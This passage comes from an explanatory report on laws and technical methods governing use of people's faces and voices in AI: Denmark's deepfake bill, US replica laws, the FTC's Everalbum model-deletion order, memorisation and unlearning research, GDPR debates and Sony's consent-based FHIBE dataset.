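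Like Meta in the suit over facial data, Apple argues that the plaintiffs have shown only that their recordings are on the internet, not that it trained on them. Lehrman and Sage did not have this problem, because Lovo had told their lawyers which recordings it used. Marin and the others will probably need the companies' records to prove that. If they get those records, the Illinois law may help them more than New York's would, because it restricts collecting a voiceprint even if no listener hears a clone.

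## Denmark's bill on digital imitations of people

The American plaintiffs had to sue over AI under existing laws on advertising, contracts and biometric data. Denmark's government has instead proposed a new right that would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or movements. The right would be part of the Copyright Act, but people would not need to have created anything to be protected.

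### From the 2025 agreement to the 2026 bill

On 26 June 2025, the three parties then in government and six others agreed to change the Copyright Act. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025) sets out the agreement, under which a bill would be proposed the following winter. Many articles have since mistakenly described the agreement as a law that Denmark passed in 2025.

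The Danish Ministry of Culture consulted the public in summer 2025 on a draft that would have taken effect on 31 March 2026. EU countries must send planned national rules for online services to the European Commission, and the ministry submitted its *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) on 31 October. By then the start date had moved to 1 July 2026. The Commission sent comments on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Such comments do not block a law, but the government must take them into account as far as it can.

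Both start dates passed without a law. On 8 October 2026 Zenia Stampe, a new culture minister whose party had backed the 2025 agreement from opposition, introduced a new bill. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the new year. The Danish parliament still had to read the bill three times before the final vote.

The new bill keeps the two protections agreed in 2025, one for everybody and one for performers. The ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version it sent to the Commission, explains how they were meant to work, but details that the Commission criticised may have changed since.

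### What counts as an imitation

Section 73a of the draft requires a person's consent before anyone makes a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their physical characteristics available to the public. These characteristics include appearance, voice and way of moving. Imitating just one of them also requires consent if people could mistake the imitation for the real person, as they might with a very distinctive voice.

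An imitation is "realistic" if it is likely to cause confusion. In the ministry's examples, neon green skin and pink eyes would probably take an imitation outside the law, but discreet fangs or elf ears might not. A digital painting of someone is also outside it, because nobody would take it for a recording. The law covers realistic imitations made with any technique, including ordinary editing software as well as AI. Sharing an imitation breaks the rule whether it is done carelessly or on purpose.

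This test is harder to meet than the one in Yin's case, where the Beijing court thought that watermarks made no difference. Under the Danish draft, a clearly labelled clone of her voice would probably be lawful, because listeners would know that it wasn't her. According to COMMUNIA's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026), the Commission pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires labels on many deepfakes, so a publisher who obeyed it might also escape the Danish law. A label removes much of the harm to a politician in a faked speech, but it does little for a voice actor whose customers are happy with the copy.

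Under the bill, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, which is close to the GDPR's definition, and the publisher has to prove that it was given. The person can withdraw consent at any time, but the withdrawal applies only to future publication. If they gave consent as part of a contract, contract law determines the consequences they face for withdrawing it.

Section 65a would give performers a separate right that concerns a performance rather than a person. It would cover a fake recording of an author reading from her book, while Section 73a would cover a fake television interview with her.

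| | Everyone (Section 73a) | Performers (Section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs consent | Publishing a realistic imitation of someone's appearance, voice or movements | Publishing a realistic imitation of an artistic performance |
| Who has the right | Any person of any nationality | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area |
| Collective licences | No | Possible |
| Money | Damages under general Danish rules | A reasonable fee for the use, plus damages |
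| Duration | 50 years after the year of death | 50 years after the year of death |

Section 65a would also protect acrobats and magicians, whom current law leaves out because they don't perform a literary or artistic work. The section excludes sport, so athletes like the basketball players in *Maloney* would have only the general right. Tribute bands could continue, since live imitations aren't digital.

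### Satire and misinformation

The general right does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of the powerful, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry gives the example of a realistic fake of the chief of police calling for vigilante justice. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same rule in the October bill.

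Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A member of parliament raised the objection with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* and asked how the government would avoid harming free expression. The concern seems justified, because satire often works by being briefly believable, and cautious platforms may remove doubtful cases. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

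Someone used a picture from Stampe's profile to make a deepfake video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that the video might have carried a satire label at the end, but that seeing her own face and body manipulated was still deeply invasive. Stampe had taken the picture herself, which gave her a possible copyright claim. Karttunen points out in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that most targets of deepfakes don't own the copyright in the source material.

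### Getting an imitation removed

The agreement's main aim was to get imitations off social media. The person who spreads one would face no fine or prison sentence under the new rules, though a court could award damages. The work falls mostly to the platforms, under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA):

1. The imitated person reports the video to the platform. The DSA lets anyone report content that is illegal under EU or national law, but the report has to explain why it is illegal.
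2. At present that explanation can be difficult. Denmark's criminal law on identity theft requires improper use of someone's image and intent, and its marketing law covers only commercial use. Under Section 73a, the person would need to show that the imitation is realistic and that they never agreed to it.
3. If the platform accepts the report, it removes the video for users in Denmark. Regulators can fine a platform that neglects its duties under the DSA.

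People in other countries could still watch a video removed in Denmark unless their own laws also made it illegal. Removal in Denmark may be nearly all a Danish schoolgirl needs if the audience is her classmates, but it would help a musician with listeners across Europe much less.

### A model that never produces a likeness

Suppose the wedding took place in Denmark, and a Danish company trains an image generator on several hundred photographs of the guest from the photographer's public page. The model never produces a picture that anyone could mistake for her.

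Section 73a gives the guest no claim at any stage. The company copied genuine photographs, which are not digitally generated imitations, and the model it then trained is not an imitation either. The draft lets people make even a realistic imitation if they keep it private, and training comes a step before that. According to the ministry's notes on performers, the harm comes from publication. Finally, the pictures that the company's customers generate show people who don't look like the guest.

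The same Copyright Act regulates AI training through the EU exceptions for text and data mining, which are in its Sections 11b and 11c, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The photographer could therefore opt out, but the person photographed would have to rely on the GDPR, which the bill leaves in place.

Suppose a stranger uploads one picture of a wedding guest to an AI generator and posts a convincing video of her insulting the bride. He would violate the bill's Section 73a even if the generator's developer never trained on a picture of her. He would not violate it by showing the video only to friends at a private party, though Danish criminal law already punishes people for making sexual fakes, even if they never publish them.

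One remedy in the draft might still apply to a trained model. A court could order the destruction of copies that infringe Section 73a, and possibly of tools used mainly to make them. Those tools could arguably include a network trained on one singer's recordings to produce fake songs for release, but could not include a general image generator, since nearly all of its output shows other people.

### Whether the right belongs in copyright law

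The ministry said it chose the Copyright Act because the general right is closely related to the one for performers, and because the act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. The ministry doesn't claim that the new rights are copyright, and its draft would rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act".

Supporters mostly argue that the bill would make takedowns easier. Karttunen reports that Danish lawyers welcomed the greater certainty for victims, and that the Danish Media Council for Children and Young People expected the bill to help victims get material removed. Large platforms also have long experience with copyright complaints, and their staff are used to asking whether the complainant gave permission.

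These are good reasons to create the right, but they don't show that it has to be in copyright law. The DSA applies to every kind of illegal content, so victims could also base a report on a separate personality rights law. The location matters more for performers, because the draft would extend to them the stricter platform rules of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Under those rules, large sharing sites must try to block unlicensed material, not just remove it after a complaint. The Commission objected that platforms would in effect have to filter for realistic imitations of performances, which goes beyond what the directive intended.

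COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, told the ministry in the consultation that it supports the aim of protecting people but wants Denmark to create a general personality right instead (COMMUNIA, 2025). Its main argument, similar to Rothman's, is that the purpose of copyright does not fit people's likenesses. The Commission shares this argument and invited Denmark to consider a different law for the general right.

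The Commission said that Denmark could not protect performers' rights for 50 years after a performer's death, because EU law fixes the term at 50 years after the performance. A right outside copyright would probably avoid that problem.

Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor, raised a more basic objection in August 2025. According to a parliamentary question recorded by the Folketinget (2025), he argued that copyright traditionally supports sharing through licences and payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. Copyright's link to licensing also creates a risk for the people depicted, because authors routinely sign over their copyright, and a record company or employer could ask for a person's likeness in the same standard contract.

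The draft only partly guards against this. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, ordinary people's consent must be individual, and no collecting society could license their faces. People could also withdraw their consent. But the ministry's explanation adds that they may transfer the consent and the right to later use of an imitation by agreement. It is unclear how these rules fit together, including what a company that has bought the right to pass on an imitation would still own after the person withdraws consent. For performers, the ordinary copyright rules on transfer would apply, so a young singer could sign away control over imitations of her performances along with her first album.

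Actors who want to earn money from their own replicas would have little use for a right they could not license. Denmark could use the Copyright Act or another law to allow licences but forbid outright sales, as is the case with many personality rights. That limit would protect people more than moving the right to a different statute without it.

### Tennessee, New York and Congress

American lawmakers have responded to digital imitations mainly by extending the right of publicity. In March 2024, Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which protects a person's name, photograph, likeness and voice, including simulations of the voice. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose or function is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

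That second rule goes further than Denmark's because it can apply to a developer before any user has published anything. A website that offers unauthorised clones of famous singers would be an obvious target. But the rule still concerns what the tool does, not what its maker trained it on, so it doesn't cover a company whose generator never draws the wedding guest. The right is also property that people can transfer, and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. This helps singers who can't afford a lawsuit, but it also gives the company a say in enforcing the right to the artist's voice.

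New York has two relevant laws. One, in force since 2021, requires consent from a dead performer's heirs or other rights holders before a producer uses a digital replica in a scripted film or a musical performance, for 40 years after the death. It is the law that Lovo unsuccessfully cited to argue that the living had no such protection. The other, in force since January 2025, deals with the danger of signing too much away. It makes a contract clause about a digital replica unenforceable if three conditions are all met:

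- the replica would replace work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically;
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person.

The law has a narrow purpose. A company can comply by properly describing the uses, and the law does not cover a clause that allows training but no replica.

The NO FAKES Act would apply across the United States. After its committee approval in June 2026, it still needed votes in the full Senate and the House of Representatives. The version introduced in April 2025 covered products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, as Tennessee's law does, and required platforms to remove replicas after a complaint, as Denmark's bill would. It let living people license the right but not assign it outright.

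| Law | Status | What it restricts | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's Section 73a | Bill introduced in October 2026 | Publishing a realistic imitation | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness, or distributing a tool made mainly to produce one | Not directly, though it can block the tool that results |
| New York's law on dead performers | In force since 2021 | Using their digital replicas in certain productions | No |
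| New York's law on contracts | In force since January 2025 | Enforcing vague replica clauses | No |
| NO FAKES Act | Through committee in June 2026 | Producing or distributing a replica | No |

Lawmakers have a sensible reason to regulate only the output. A replica shows whose face or voice somebody used, so a court can decide the case without examining a training set. The cases of the Chengdu voice actor and the plaintiffs suing Meta show how hard it is to prove what went into a model. But this approach lets a company use a person's pictures for any training that leaves no visible trace of them, unless data protection or biometric law applies.

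### Likeness and copyright in Sora 2

OpenAI tried similar rules in a product before any of the new bills became law. On 30 September 2025 it launched Sora 2, a video generator, with an app for sharing the results. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which OpenAI called a cameo. They could choose who used it, withdraw that permission, and delete videos in which they appeared. Copyright holders, by contrast, at first had to tell OpenAI if they did not want their characters in Sora videos.

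Studios protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them more control, closer to the opt-in rule for likenesses. For a brief period, a person who owned no copyright had more say over Sora's output than the owner of a famous cartoon, which is an unusual reversal. The difference is defensible, because a video of a cartoon character might cost its owner some money, whereas a private person could lose a job or a relationship over a convincing video of them.

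OpenAI's opt-in rule did not always work. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users could generate his voice and likeness without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in October after he complained to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In their joint statement, OpenAI also repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act. Dead people could not record a cameo, and users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate persuaded OpenAI to pause them. Denmark's proposed right would not have helped the estate, because it would end 50 years after death and King died in 1968.

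OpenAI's permission system also covered only what Sora produced. The company said its training data included publicly available material from the internet, and no cameo setting let people remove videos of themselves from that data. People who never opened the app were therefore protected against imitation by default, at least in principle, but were not asked about training.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. The agreement left out actors' likenesses and voices, which suggests both companies thought these needed separate permission. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down, and the Disney deal collapsed. The likeness rules were company policy and never bound the makers of other video generators, so users could go on making the same videos with those tools.

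## The Everalbum order and removing a person from a trained model

OpenAI's cameo settings let people keep themselves out of Sora's videos but don't remove them from the underlying model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had already gone further in 2021, when it ordered the photo storage company Everalbum to delete its face recognition models and some of the photos used to train them.

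### Training on family albums

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos online, and about 12 million people installed it. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by face and let users tag each face with a name or a label such as "Mom". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the feature was on by default and users could not turn it off. In May 2018 Everalbum began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the EU whether they wanted it. It did not ask users elsewhere until April 2019. About 300,000 people answered, and roughly a quarter said no.

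Meanwhile, Everalbum was building its own face recognition. Four times between September 2017 and August 2019, it cut faces out of users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets. Its scripts kept a face only if it was sharp, large enough and not a duplicate, and if a user had tagged the same person in a minimum number of pictures. Everalbum's users had identified which photos showed the same person by naming their friends and relatives, whereas MegaFace's makers had needed software to guess this for Flickr photos.

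The company seems to have considered the law when choosing whose photos to use. It left American and EU residents out of the second dataset, and residents of the EU and the three states out of the third. For the fourth, it used only photos from users who had turned face recognition on. It put the resulting technology into the app and sold it to other businesses, under the name Paravision, for security, access control and payments.

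The FTC accused Everalbum of falsely telling users that it would use face recognition only if they turned it on, and that deactivating an account would delete the photos in it. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, and the company kept all their photos until at least October 2019. The FTC did not charge that training on people's faces without consent is illegal. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations, and the order became final in May 2021. The order included no fine because, as the FTC (2021) told a privacy group that had asked for one, the law doesn't allow fines for a first offence of this kind. According to the law firm Weil, Paravision had settled an Illinois biometric lawsuit over the same photos in February 2021.

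### Whose consent the order required

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required three deletions:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate their account;
- within 90 days, every face template computed from the pictures of a user who had not expressly agreed to it;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from users' pictures.

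The last of these was the broadest, covering even the August 2019 model, although every user whose photos went into it had turned face recognition on. Those users had agreed to have their photos sorted into albums, but the order treats training as a separate purpose that needs its own explanation and consent.

But Everalbum needs consent only from the "User", defined as someone who has downloaded, accessed or used the company's software. Suppose the wedding photographer had kept her pictures in Ever. The guest would have benefited from the deletion of every model trained on her face. But if the photographer then clicked "Yes", Everalbum could compute a new template of the guest's face and train a new model on it without asking the guest. The guest's picture would also have stayed in the photographer's account throughout.

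Everalbum's help page also treated a user's consent as covering everyone pictured. It told users that by turning on face recognition they were confirming that "you have the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos". The FTC quoted this sentence, but objected only that most users had never had the chance to turn the feature on. It didn't ask whether a user can consent for everyone in an album. This is understandable in a case about deception, since Everalbum had made no promises to people without accounts who appeared in users' photos, and so had broken none to them. The order was therefore designed to protect account holders, and any protection it gave other people was incidental.

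An order can protect depicted people directly. In December 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition on shoppers. The FTC required the company to delete the pictures it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The shoppers had no accounts with the system and had uploaded nothing, but the FTC could act on their behalf because the law also forbids unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise.

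### Later orders, and a retreat

Making companies delete models became more attractive to the FTC in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use one of its main powers to recover money. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) links the ruling to the agency's growing interest in "algorithmic disgorgement", which means making a company give up models built on data it should not have used. Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026) reports that settlements requiring companies to delete data or algorithms became common under Lina Kahn, the FTC chair during the Biden administration, and included settlements with General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon.

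The agency has since become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to an outside company in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company, and the FTC says OkCupid did not restrict how the company could use the photos. The settlement forbids further misrepresentations but requires no deletion. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deletion remedies as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

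The photos went to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of anything, but according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the company certified to the agency in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. This was almost twelve years after it received the photos. Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models were derived from them.

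In South Korea, by contrast, the data protection commission, the PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that predicted whether customers of Apple's App Store would have enough money to pay. Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied the data of about 40 million users without their consent. The commission said that the model was built on unlawfully supplied data, so destroying it addressed the root of the violation. That reasoning would apply equally well to faces, though this model did not involve them. Edaily reports that a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties in June 2026, but that case did not concern the order to Alipay.

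In the EDPB's view, European authorities also have this power. If a developer has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority may order it to delete part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, so the authority should consider the risk to people, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. If one guest complained, a regulator would find it much easier to justify deleting a small face recogniser than a general model used by millions of people.

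Lawsuits may reach some companies that regulators don't. Photobucket, a photo host, faces a claim in Colorado that it planned to license more than 13 billion uploaded pictures for biometric analysis and AI training without valid consent. According to Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, the court has not yet decided who is right.

### What stays behind when a picture goes

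Orders like the one against Everalbum cover the model as well as the pictures because deleting a picture from the dataset affects only models trained later. An image generator is a very long list of numbers called weights. The training program tries to remove the noise from a picture, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next picture starts from the adjusted weights. After billions of such steps, nobody can subtract the effect of one picture, because every later adjustment depended on the earlier ones.

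Most pictures leave very little behind in a trained model. The first versions of Stable Diffusion took up about four gigabytes and drew on a dataset of 2.3 billion captioned pictures. That is less than two bytes per picture, which is too little to store a face. But training doesn't divide the space equally. Memorisation mostly affects duplicates, because a picture that appears hundreds of times in the dataset moves the weights in the same direction hundreds of times, and the model may end up able to reproduce it.

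The best-known measurement comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, they took that as a sign that the model was reproducing a training picture. They found 109 near-copies of training pictures, and about 63 of these (58%) were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

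Those 63 are few for such a large search, especially since the researchers deliberately looked where copies were most likely. But the search could find only the copies that its prompts and tests brought out, so the true number is probably higher. The people in the pictures need not have been very famous, since a single publicity portrait reused by many websites would be enough.

### How many pictures it takes to imitate someone

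A model can also draw a recognisable person without copying any particular photograph of them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many training pictures this requires, a number they call the imitation threshold.

The proper experiment would be to train many copies of a model, each with a different number of pictures of the same person, and see when the likeness appears. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million, so they compared different people in existing models instead. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, ranging from the obscure to the very famous, and did the following for each person:

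1. They searched the training captions for the person's name, then used face recognition to check how many of those pictures really showed the person. On average only 60% did.
2. They generated 1,000 pictures of the person, using five prompts such as "X's face portrait".
3. They computed a face template for each picture and measured how similar the generated faces were to the real ones.
4. They sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical method to find where the average similarity jumped.

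| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

They give an overall threshold of 200 to 600 pictures for faces and artistic styles, although their figures for classical art styles were as low as 112. Below the threshold, the similarity between real and generated faces was close to zero. As a check, 15 volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 of the celebrities. The volunteers' ratings matched the threshold for 33 of the 40 (82.5%).

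The method assumes that people within a group are interchangeable, so that a celebrity with 300 pictures shows what would have happened to another celebrity with 300. It also assumes that nothing else connected with the number of pictures affects the likeness, and that every picture counts equally. The study's own results contradict the last assumption. Politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did, which probably explains their lower threshold. Cacee Cobb, a celebrity, had 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model drew her badly. The model might need far fewer than 234 pictures to imitate someone if they were all clear, captioned portraits.

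Counting pictures by a single name can also make the total too low. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her rather well. Another 12,177 pictures had captions that spelled her name "Thandie". Most of the people whom the model imitated despite a low count also had a second name. This supports the idea of a threshold, but it also shows how easily people could underestimate how many pictures of them are in the training data.

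Verma and colleagues conclude that the models they tested cannot imitate anyone with fewer than 200 training pictures. That seems too strong, because the threshold is a group average and people disagreed with it about seven celebrities. They don't claim that their numbers apply to other models. Outsiders can't easily test this on newer generators, because most companies don't publish their training data.

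### A private person with a dozen photographs

Suppose Stable Diffusion's training data includes twelve photographs of the wedding guest, all captioned with her full name, although the alt text of a wedding picture would more likely read "guests on the terrace". Twelve is about a twentieth of the lowest threshold for faces, so a prompt with her name will almost certainly produce a picture of a stranger.

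The developer has still used her pictures. It copied twelve files and trained on each, probably several times, and each pass moved the weights a little towards drawing faces, dresses and terraces more convincingly. The laws on digital replicas give her no claim, because no replica of her exists.

This could change if one of the twelve pictures had spread across hundreds of websites, because the model might then have memorised it. It could also change if somebody used the twelve to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on a few examples, and a dozen pictures are plenty.

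Her dozen photographs can be negligible in an image generator's training data but good material for training a face recogniser. Everalbum kept only people with a minimum number of tagged pictures. MegaFace's training set had about seven pictures per person, so twelve labelled photographs would put her above that average.

### Ways to remove someone

Retraining the model without the person's pictures is the only method certain to remove their influence, provided the developer finds all the pictures. It is also expensive. The $10 million estimate for finding one person's threshold is based on about 17 training runs, or roughly $600,000 for each run of a 2022 model, and today's largest models cost far more. A developer can't retrain for each request, but it can collect requests and leave the pictures out of the next model's training data, as Meta promised the Cologne court. The old model stays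 in use in the meantime.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid full retraining by adjusting the model's existing weights. To remove an identity, a developer can fine-tune the model until a prompt with the person's name produces what a generic prompt, for example "a woman", produced before. This breaks the association between the name and the face. It does little for someone whose name was never in a caption, because the model never learned that association.

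Other methods target particular pictures. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025), Silas Alberti and colleagues fine-tuned models to do well on the pictures to keep and badly on those to forget. On Stable Diffusion, this reduced memorisation for nearly 90% of the prompts they tried. Similar results would help most of the people in Carlini's 63 photographs, but not all of them. The method also only reduces the copying of individual pictures, so a celebrity who appears in thousands of them would still be recognisable in the model's output.

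Filters block certain requests or results without changing the model. A filter on names can refuse any prompt that mentions the person, but one that blocked "Thandiwe Newton" and ignored "Thandie" would miss the name attached to nearly all of her training pictures. A filter on faces compares each generated picture with a stored template of the person's face, so she has to let the company keep her biometric data to avoid being depicted. It would also block pictures of people who look like her. Both kinds of filter work only while the company controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads a model such as Stable Diffusion can leave them out.

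### Checking that someone is gone

When a regulator orders a company to delete a whole model, the evidence that it complied is mostly paperwork. Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had deleted everything, and report on its compliance a year later. FTC staff could inspect its records, interview its employees and pose as customers. The order didn't require an outside expert to examine the company's servers, and an expert would have struggled to prove that no copy existed anywhere. The threat of a perjury charge is probably a better deterrent than an inspection.

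Unlearning is harder to check because the model still exists, and a tester has to find out what it can still produce. A tester can type in the person's name and compare the results with real photographs, as Verma and colleagues did. Passing this test shows only that the name no longer produces the person's likeness. In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues tested several methods for erasing concepts from image generators. They searched for artificial inputs, rather than words, that would bring the concepts back, and they recovered erased concepts with every method tested, without changing the models' weights.

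This finding is harder to interpret when the concept is a person, because a similar search can make a model draw a face that was not in its training data. A good generator can draw almost any face if the input describes it precisely enough. To show that a model still retains information about the guest after unlearning, a tester would have to find inputs that produce her face more easily for that model than for one never trained on her, and usually no such comparison model exists.

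Membership inference has the same difficulty. The tester checks whether the model performs unusually well on a particular picture, which would suggest that the picture was in its training data. The EDPB lists this among the attacks that developers should test against, but it also cites a 2024 paper in which Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that such tests cannot prove what a model trained on, because the tester doesn't know how often a picture outside the training data would get the same score. The board adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered.

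### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR gives the guest a right to have her personal data deleted. Whether this right applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about that.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models contain no personal data. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, so a name like "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only how likely these pieces are to follow each other in different contexts, which is information about language, not about a particular person. Researchers have made models repeat personal details from their training data, but the Hamburg authority doubts that this changes the legal position, because such attacks take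 expertise and checking the result requires access to the training data. Under EU case law, data are personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort.

As a result, people can demand that a company correct or delete what a chatbot says about them, but not anything in the model itself. A company can also lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully, because the violation ended with the training.

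Five months later the EDPB rejected any general rule of this kind. Some models clearly contain personal data because they are built to produce it, and the board's example is a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice. Lovo's clones and the copy of Yin's voice would both qualify. For other models, an authority has to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data, whether someone extracts the data from the weights or obtains it through prompts, even by accident. The authority has to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model the public can download needs more testing than one only employees can use. If the developer can't document its claim that the model is anonymous, the authority may treat that as a violation in itself.

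The token argument would also exclude compressed photographs, which are personal data even though they are only lists of numbers until software decodes them. Hamburg rejects a similar comparison with encryption because a key can restore an encrypted text in full, while no key restores all of a model's training data. That is true, but a model contains a person's data if even one picture of her can be recovered, and prompting with the caption was enough to recover each of Carlini's 63 photographs. The argument about effort is stronger, at least for language models behind a company's safeguards. It is weaker for an image generator that anyone can run at home, because typing a name takes no expertise.

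Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, go further than the EDPB. They argue that all large language models memorise some of their training data, so the GDPR continues to apply to a model after training if those data included personal data. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), likewise said that models can reproduce personal information word for word. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. In its view, a model contains only the few personal details that it memorised because they appeared often, and these count as personal data only if somebody is reasonably likely to use a prompt that retrieves them.

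VISCHER's account fits the measurements best. It implies that Stable Diffusion contains personal data about a celebrity with thousands of pictures and about an unknown person whose portrait the model can reproduce. The model probably contains none about the guest with twelve photographs. Even if the model fails the EDPB's test because of other people, her right to deletion covers only data about her, and the weights may contain none.

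That makes the legality of the training more important for her than the dispute about models. If the weights contain no personal data, the EDPB accepts that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use, even if the training was unlawful. An authority can still punish the developer for the training and, in principle, order it to delete the model. An order like the one the FTC gave Everalbum would help someone whose pictures leave no trace in the model more than any right to have her data erased.

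## FHIBE: a dataset built on each person's consent

A developer that asks people before using their pictures has much less to delete afterwards. In November 2025, Sony AI, a research division of Sony, released a dataset built this way, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid for the pictures and required a signed consent form from each person shown.

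Developers can use FHIBE to test whether vision software works equally well for different people. IBM collected faces from Flickr for the same purpose. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares FHIBE with 27 datasets that researchers had used for such tests. Most came from the web, few involved any consent from the people shown, and the makers of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), some developers had decided not to check for bias because they had no acceptable pictures to use.

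### What participants read and signed

Sony left the recruiting to data vendors, companies that pay people for small online tasks, and gave them rules to follow. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, describe the procedure:

1. The vendor invited adults to submit photographs of themselves and told them the pay range. The invitation explained that Sony would publish the pictures with details such as age and ancestry, but without names or email addresses.
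2. It also warned that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes or to pose as the person online.
3. Applicants took an English test, since all the documents were in English. They had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly and could try twice.
4. Each person shown signed a consent form. It covered publishing images of their face and body along with biometric data, using them for Sony's stated purposes, and sending them to countries that might protect them less.
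5. The copyright holder signed a separate agreement for each picture.

This consent is far more specific than anything the people in MegaFace or LAION-5B agreed to, but the English test is a weak point. More than 70% of the pictures come from lower-middle-income countries, and someone who can pick a synonym for "significant" may still struggle to understand a form about biometric data. Sony also told vendors to give only technical help with signing up, so that nobody would feel rushed. This reduces the pressure to agree, but it could leave participants with nobody to explain a form they only partly understand.

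Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time each task took. The median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that wage. Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California could not take part, presumably because Sony wanted to avoid those states' biometric and privacy laws. If so, the laws that give Americans the most control over their faces kept residents of those states out of a dataset that would have asked for their consent.

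### Two signatures for each picture

The consent form let Sony publish and process a person's face, and the person could withdraw that consent. The copyright agreement gave Sony the rights it needed to license the picture to others. Submitting the photographer's portrait of the wedding guest would have required her signature on the consent form and the photographer's on the copyright agreement. Sony AI owns the finished dataset and distributes it under its own licence, but it has promised to stop publishing the data of anyone who withdraws.

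Getting both signatures was difficult even with paid participants. Of the 28,703 pictures that vendors delivered, Sony rejected 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It rejected another 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting its specifications.

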